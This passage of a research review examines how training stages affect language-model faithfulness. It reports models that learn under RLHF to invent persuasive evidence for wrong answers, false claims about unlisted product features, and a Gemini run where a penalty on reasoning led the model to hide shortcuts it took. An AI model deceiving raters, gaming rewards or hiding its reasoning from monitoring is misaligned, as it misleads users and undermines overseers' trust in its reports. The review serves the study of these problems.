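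| Task | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize in one sentence | 6.3 → 26.1 | 4.2 → 31.2 |
| Reason, then summarize | 19.1 → 21.6 | 15.3 → 26.1 |
| Answer what the study concluded | 26.3 → 23.2 | 13.0 → 35.1 |
| Say whether the document supports the claim | 28.2 → 31.4 | 34.1 → 37.5 |
| Copy out the conclusion | 1.2 → 12.1 | 1.0 → 2.5 |

When the task was to answer a question about the study, the smaller model's gap was larger after SFT than after DPO. When the task was to judge whether the document supported the claim, most of the gap in both models was present before DPO began. So the conclusion that DPO is the main cause holds best for one-sentence summaries. Reusing the document's wording may be easy in a summary, while a question prompts the model to state what it treats as true. That would explain why the SFT models looked so faithful on summaries, but the experiments don't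 test it.

To test whether safety training causes the gap, Zahraei and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B using the Tülu 3 recipe, with and without safety data. They used a classifier to find and remove answers containing refusals, warnings, moral arguments or similar cautions. They repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same.

| Training | Safety | Capability | Subjective | All documents |
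|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| SFT, no safety data | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| SFT and DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| SFT and DPO, no safety data | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data reduced the final gap on safety content by 7.5 points, but more than four-fifths of it remained. Zahraei and colleagues nonetheless call safety supervision a primary driver of unfaithfulness on such content. The classifier may have missed some relevant examples, but the overall gap still more than doubled during DPO, so ordinary preference data seems to be enough to make a model override documents that conflict with the answers it would give without them.

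The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of DPO from that of its preference data. Another algorithm might have produced the same result with the same data. They suggest this result arose because the preference data marked faithful summaries of opposing documents as the worse answers. As a partial check, they scored pairs of responses with the reward model released alongside Tülu 3. The faithful response scored higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective content and 78.6% on safety content, but in only 23.1% of pairs about plain facts. DPO doesn't use a reward model, so these scores are indirect evidence about what the models learned.

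They also reran DPO on Tülu 3 8B with rebuilt preference pairs in which the faithful summary was always preferred. The gap was 10.7 points, about half the original DPO model's 21.6 under the same conditions, but still larger than the 6.3 points of the SFT model that both runs started from. The SFT model also summarized 88.4% of the opposing documents faithfully, slightly more than the 86.7% after training on the rebuilt pairs.

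The rebuilt run therefore avoided most of the damage but did not improve on the model it started from. Part of the benefit may have come from less training, since the run used 1,119 pairs and the recipe Lambert describes for Tülu 3 used about a million. Zahraei and colleagues did not measure whether the new model had become less capable or less safe.

Only one part of their work includes a base model. They sampled 128 summaries of each document from the final version of Olmo 3 7B, labelled them as faithful or unfaithful, and measured how strongly each earlier checkpoint favoured them. The score for a summary y of a document x was

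s(x, y) = [log P(y | x) − log P(y)] / |y|

where |y| is the length of the summary. Subtracting log P(y) removes the credit a summary would get for being likely without the document. They then calculated how often a faithful summary scored higher than an unfaithful one of the same document.

Every Olmo 3 checkpoint preferred the faithful summaries overall. On safety content, the preference dropped sharply at DPO and was weaker in the final model than in the base model. On capability and subjective content, it was stronger in the final model than in the base model.

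However, a model can rank faithful summaries higher and still write unfaithful ones. On capability content, the final Olmo 3 7B had a FaithGap of 15.3 points, up from 9.7 after SFT. The candidate summaries also came from the final model, so they may not resemble what the base model would have written.

### Reinforcement learning and written reasoning

FaithConflict tests whether a model reports its source correctly. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested whether a model's written reasoning agrees with its answer and influences it. They count reasoning as faithful only if it meets two conditions:

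- **Stance consistency:** the reasoning, any explanation and the answer support the same conclusion, or the model identifies the specific point that made it change its mind.
- **Causal influence:** if researchers start the model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a different conclusion, either the reasoning that follows or the answer changes.

Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in areas including mathematics, code, law and understanding a supplied passage. OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed arguments. The researchers scored only the cases where the argument opposed the model's own conclusion, and call the share of such cases "coverage". A model passed only if its output was consistent both with and without the inserted argument.

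In the clinic example, a model would normally reason that Maria left before opening time and answer "no". Suppose researchers insert the sentence "The clinic opens at 8:00, so a doctor saw Maria before she left." The next table applies the published definitions to three possible responses.

| Response to the inserted argument | Consistent | Influenced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument and answers "yes" | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
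| Accepts the argument, then answers "no" without comment | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
| Points out that the passage gives 9:00 and answers "no" | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

The first response passes although its premise contradicts the passage, and the third fails although it is the best answer. RFEval therefore measures whether a model's conclusions follow from its reasoning, not whether that reasoning is grounded in the passage. A model that invented premises and relied on them consistently could get a high score.

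Han and colleagues compared the training stages of MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B. The score in the table is the share of cases that met both conditions.

| Model and measure | Base model | SFT only | RLVR only | SFT and RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, score | 59.33% | 60.05% | 58.74% | 46.32% |
| MiMo-7B, coverage | 69% | 74% | 54% | 72% |
| Olmo-3-7B, score | 65.87% | 61.38% | Not reported | 50.93% |
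| Olmo-3-7B, coverage | 42% | 70% | Not reported | 73% |

They conclude that SFT largely preserves or slightly improves faithfulness. That describes MiMo well, but Olmo's score falls by 4.5 points. The fall is hard to interpret because the base model's score covers only 42% of the problems, compared with 70% for the SFT model. Coverage barely changes between SFT alone and SFT with RLVR, so that comparison is fairer. The score drops by 13.7 points for MiMo and 10.5 for Olmo when RLVR is added.

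Han and colleagues suggest that the training objectives explain the difference. SFT trains a model to reproduce a coherent example, including the reasoning, while RLVR mainly rewards the format and the final answer. A model that drops a bad argument and silently gives the right answer would get the full RLVR reward but fail their test. As a check, they used a publicly available reward for reasoning steps to score outputs from four DeepSeek models. The inconsistent outputs scored slightly higher on average than the consistent ones (0.671 against 0.628).

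This explanation is plausible, but RLVR alone left MiMo's score almost unchanged. If RLVR always weakened the link between reasoning and answer, the RLVR-only model should have scored much lower. The loss may depend on how the two stages interact, or on how long each one lasted. RLVR may also make models better at recovering from mistakes, which can lower their RFEval scores even when they explain the correction. Han and colleagues found that inconsistency caused most failures, so this penalty probably accounts for only part of the drop.

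Omitting a stage had very different effects on tests of factual accuracy. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions without supplying a passage. The four reasoning models trained with both SFT and RLVR were 0.6 to 4.7 points more accurate than their non-reasoning counterparts. All five models trained only with SFT became less accurate on average, and all three trained only with RLVR did worse on TriviaQA.

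MiMo-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45.4% to 15.5% after RLVR alone, but the same kind of training left its RFEval score almost unchanged. Its RFEval score was much lower after both stages. A stage can evidently damage a model's recall without making its answers less consistent with its reasoning, so accuracy and consistency need separate tests.

The advantage of a complete pipeline is less secure than these results suggest. Yao and colleagues compared three of the four fully trained models with chat models, one of which was the same model with reasoning switched off, but they compared most of the partly trained models with base models. They also used released models instead of training their own, so the data and the amount of training differed. GLM-4-Z1-32B, the only fully trained model they compared with a base model, did score higher than the base model on TriviaQA, with 70.8% against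 68.1%.

RLVR usually leaves written reasoning unscored, but Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without properly doing the task.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a training run with a penalty on reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features suggesting shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

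The comparison run is convincing evidence that the penalty made the model's reasoning less faithful, although this was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. The reasoning was less faithful because it left out what the model was doing. Google did not report whether the model also made up other reasons, so this is evidence only that the model concealed its reasons.

### Conflicting results for supervised fine-tuning

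SFT is the stage closest to dialogue tuning, because it usually trains the model on example conversations. The studies disagree about its effects. It slightly raised MiMo's RFEval score and lowered Olmo's, and models trained only with SFT recalled fewer facts. In the FaithConflict tests, the gap after SFT was small for summaries but large for some other tasks. Goyal and colleagues found that reliance on a supplied passage rose and then fell during SFT, so the result may also depend on when training stops.

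Some of these disagreements arise because "SFT" covers different kinds of training. For reasoning models, it often means training on long worked solutions, and the SFT-only models that Yao and colleagues tested had mostly been trained on the outputs of stronger reasoning models. A loss of accuracy after training on another model's mathematical reasoning is weak evidence about the effects of training on conversations. Tülu 3's results are more relevant to ordinary dialogue tuning because its SFT data covers a broad range of instructions.

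There is more agreement that the largest losses come after SFT, but not about which stage causes them. Zahraei and colleagues found that the FaithGap grew mainly during DPO and changed little during RLVR, while Han and colleagues attribute the drop in their scores to RLVR. Both could be right, since reporting a source correctly and following one's own reasoning are different abilities. But Olmo 3's developers apply DPO between SFT and RLVR, and Han and colleagues give no separate score for DPO, so some of the decline they attribute to RLVR in Olmo may have occurred during DPO.

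Measuring the base models' FaithGap would help most in determining how dialogue tuning affects faithfulness. After SFT, Tülu 3 8B had a gap of 26.3 points on questions about the documents. If its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, already had a similar gap, SFT would have added almost nothing. If the base model had no gap, SFT would account for all 26.3 points, and DPO would have slightly reduced the gap on that task.

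## Whether human raters reward or notice fabricated evidence

Preference tuning can teach a model to make up evidence only if the person or model judging its answers doesn't penalize made-up evidence. Training does nothing to discourage invented reasons that the judge overlooks, and it encourages them when the judge prefers answers because of them.

### Approval of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. Their questions came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes to judge each answer, and most people would need about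 15 minutes to read the whole passage. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

The model was Llama 2 7B, which the researchers had already fine-tuned on 531 examples of answers with arguments. The experiment therefore compares a fine-tuned model before and after RLHF, not a base model with a chat model. The researchers ran RLHF twice, once with a task-specific reward model and once with a general one. The task-specific one imitated people's ratings of answers and arguments for questions of this kind. The general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chat models.

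| Reward model | Change in approval of all answers | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The model hardly became more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The evaluators used the full three minutes in both conditions, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general one, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people.

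The researchers then read the arguments and found that the model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. Both versions, for example, invented support for the same wrong answer about a character called Park. An evaluator judged that the pre-RLHF version's evidence did not support the answer, but wrote that the tuned version's evidence "directly states that Park's disguise was so good". On another question, the pre-RLHF version argued at length for option A and then switched to B, which made an evaluator suspicious, while the tuned version defended the wrong option throughout.

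Some misleading evidence came from the passage itself. When asked whether beings called the Belphins were robots or aliens, both versions of the model wrongly chose aliens and quoted the story as evidence. An evaluator rejected the earlier version's quotation as irrelevant but accepted the tuned version's. Checking that a quotation appears in the passage would not have caught this error.

These findings support the claim that tuning can make fabricated evidence harder to detect, which is narrower than the hypothesis. Wen and colleagues did not count fabrications, so their results don't establish whether RLHF made them more common. The examples also can't show how much of the rise in approval came from fabricated evidence rather than from clearer or more consistent writing.

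They also trained a model rewarded only for correct answers. Approval of its wrong answers rose much less, and its explanations were generally so unconvincing that evaluators often chose "I'm not sure". This suggests that the persuasive arguments came from rewarding persuasion, not from reinforcement learning alone.

### Training without the passage

The most serious objection is that the original code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens during training, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found when they examined it for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received only the question, the options and the model's response, and none of the story.

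A model trained this way can rarely work out the right answer, and its reward can't depend on whether the answer matches the story, but it can still get a higher reward by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the resulting models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. They put the original model's accuracy at roughly 52% before RLHF and 50% after, the latter being the rate expected from guessing between two options.

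They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they kept the newer model but shortened its stories and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounted for most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return, so the older model or the prompting must also have contributed to it.

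Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long source. That situation is reasonable to study, but the experiment tests only training in which nobody checks the source. It doesn't show what happens when the reward model can read the passage, as it often can when a user pastes in a short document.

The critique only partly undermines the human result. The evaluators had the passage and still approved about two-thirds of the tuned model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study, so nobody knows whether people would also approve more wrong answers from the model trained with the full story. That model would make fewer errors, but they might be just as persuasive.

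The three-minute limit, which Wen and colleagues took from earlier studies, is another reason for caution. The study tested only that limit for reading-comprehension questions, so it can't show how quickly errors would fall with more time. Wen and colleagues separately criticize crowdsourced feedback because it often comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend only a minute on a judgement. Developers who pay trained annotators to check sources could get much better judgements.

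### Claims about missing product details

*Machine Bullshit* provides clearer evidence that training can increase unsupported claims. In its shopping test, an assistant can read eight features for each of three products, while the customer sees only the prices. The customer asks about one feature, such as whether a television has an OLED screen. For some products that feature is listed as "not specified", so the supplied text lacks the answer, just as the clinic passage lacks a reason.

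The table shows what Llama 3 8B told customers about features that its information left unspecified.

| What the model said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The information is missing | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| The product lacks the feature | 16.8% | 5.8% |

For products explicitly described as lacking the feature, false claims that they had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way. In one example, the descriptions of two televisions didn't list a panel type, and Llama 2 originally wrote this in its reply to the customer. After RLHF, it wrote that they "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks", features the customer would associate with OLED. It gave this as a reason to consider the televisions, although nothing in the descriptions supported it.

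The study also measured a "Bullshit Index", defined as

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability the model assigns to a statement and whether it asserts that statement. An index near 1 means that its assertions are almost unrelated to its own estimates. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF.

An automated judge then labelled four kinds of misleading language. In the shopping test, misleading but literally true statements increased by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8%, and weasel words (vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement) by 26.8%. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios involving 100 kinds of assistant, unverified claims rose by only 9.4%, and on political questions by 4.2%. The large increases therefore seem to depend on a close match between the training and the test.

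These labels are less reliable than the counts of claims about product features. Human annotators agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). The automated judge matched the majority human label 70% to 90% of the time, but the majority label is a weak standard when annotators disagree this much.

The tuned models came from an earlier experiment by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, where a chat model, Llama-3.1-70B, supplied the "human feedback" for training. It played the customer, chose a product and compared two assistants' service without being told whether the product met the customer's needs, so an assistant could earn a good rating with a false promise and face no penalty. The models already wrote like customer-service assistants before RLHF, so this is another comparison between two stages of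 tuning.

Liang and colleagues tested the resulting Llama 3 model on 200 people. Their average satisfaction was 3.74 out of 5 immediately after the conversation, but 2.65 once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. Of those who bought something, 64% regretted it. Other participants used a version trained on ratings that a judge gave after seeing the outcome. Their average satisfaction was 3.69 at first and 3.71 after they learned the outcome.

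The similar first ratings suggest that people didn't notice the false claims, but they are little evidence that people preferred them. The two groups rated different assistants, and a side-by-side comparison might have shown a clearer preference. Training with a simulated customer that rewarded promises it couldn't check was enough to teach the behaviour.

### Votes for cited answers

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from real users comparing answers from chat models that could search the web. Users tended to prefer longer answers, a bias also seen in reward models. They also tended to prefer answers with more citations. For a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for.

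They related these counts to the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, in which

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

Here d is the normalized difference between answers A and B on some feature, and β measures how strongly that feature predicts a win. The value of β was 0.29 for claims with supporting citations and 0.27 for claims with irrelevant ones. If d is 1 and all else is equal, answer A has a 57% chance of winning with either value. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

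Some of the irrelevant citations were attached to connections the model had made up or inferences that went beyond the source. A user who doesn't open the link may take such a citation as evidence. But the votes don't show that the citations caused the preference, because an answer with more irrelevant citations may also contain more useful detail. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational.

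Researchers judging answers in their own field seem to be more careful. *SciArena* (2025) collected scientists' votes on answers to research questions and found that they clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Longer answers still had an advantage, but the coefficient was 0.14, compared with 0.33 in Search Arena.

That remaining advantage may not reflect a preference for length. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and found that length no longer had a significant effect after accounting for which models wrote the answers and how much distinct content each answer contained. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while drawing on a wider range of sources raised it by 1.8. In a second,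 much smaller dataset, experts also penalized answers whose citations did not match their reference lists.

A mismatched reference list is easier to spot than a real paper that doesn't support the claim, so expert raters might still miss many invented reasons. Still, the contrast with Search Arena suggests that not all raters prefer unsupported evidence, and that it matters whose votes developers use for training.

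### Automated judges

Chat models now supply many of the preferences used in training, and they often judge answers without access to the sources. Hou and colleagues gave the same scientific answers to four open models. Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers, while Skywork, a dedicated reward model, showed almost no preference for length. All four models favoured a wider range of citations more strongly than the scientists did, although the models could not open any of the cited sources.

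*VERITYGATE* (2026) came closest to comparing supported and unsupported explanations directly. A judge model compared two explanations of the same result without seeing the underlying evidence. One explanation contained only statements that had passed a check against that evidence, and the other had no such grounding. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, the grounded explanations scored 0.30, 0.41 and 0.42 for the three models that wrote them, so the judge favored the ungrounded explanations for all three models.

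The judge also chose whichever explanation came first 83% of the time. The researchers reversed the order of each pair to balance this out, but such a strong bias makes the size of the remaining preference hard to interpret. The ungrounded explanations may have won because they were more fluent rather than because they contained unsupported reasons. A better test would add one invented reason to an otherwise identical answer and use human raters as well.

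False support can also sway more capable judges. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) finds that weak judges accept more wrong answers when they can read the reasoning behind them. Strong judges are more selective, but reasoning that looks sound can still mislead them. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 identified 95.3% of the hardest false claims without fabricated evidence. Its accuracy fell to 38.8% with the first round of fabricated evidence and to 24.6% by the fifth.

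This makes it harder to dismiss the problem as a weakness of Llama 2 or of hurried readers. However, the researchers designed that evidence to deceive, and a chat model's invented reasons may be much easier to reject. It is also fairly reasonable for judges to believe a claim that comes with apparently good evidence if they have no way to check it.

### Giving the judge something to check

One remedy is the hindsight training that Liang and colleagues tested, in which the simulated customer learned whether its purchase met the requirement before rating the assistant. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options did. In the human study, regret fell from 64% to 23%. The method works best when a bad answer has a visible consequence. A made-up reason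 for Maria's departure might never have a visible consequence, especially since the conclusion that she didn't see a doctor is correct.

For questions about a text, the judge could instead compare each reason with the passage. Chen and colleagues' reward for factual accuracy similarly checked claims against web search results, and it reduced the number of unsupported claims. But a judge with access to the source may not always prefer faithful answers, since Tülu 3's reward model favoured faithful summaries less often on safety content than on subjective content.

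A judge that checks evidence also needs a sensible rule for information it can't find. *NEIGHBOR* (2026) compared an automated judge with an expert on 350 answers from systems that help residents with local services. The judge treated any specific detail missing from a reference answer as fabricated. The expert accepted such details if they didn't contradict the reference, and read citation markers as pointers to retrieved documents.

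For one question about a regulation on fees, the reference answer referred readers to a separate pricing policy, while three versions of the system gave the same rates per square metre. The expert gave all three answers 8 for avoiding hallucination, and the judge gave them 2 or 3. Across all answers, the judge's scores on this measure averaged 1.60 points lower than the expert's, and the gap was 2.29 points for systems that could retrieve documents.

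The expert's rule was more lenient, so the higher scores don't prove that every added detail was correct. But a judge that penalizes everything outside a short reference answer would discourage a model from using additional documents, even when they support its answer. To distinguish an invented premise from a retrieved fact, the judge needs the documents the model had when it answered.
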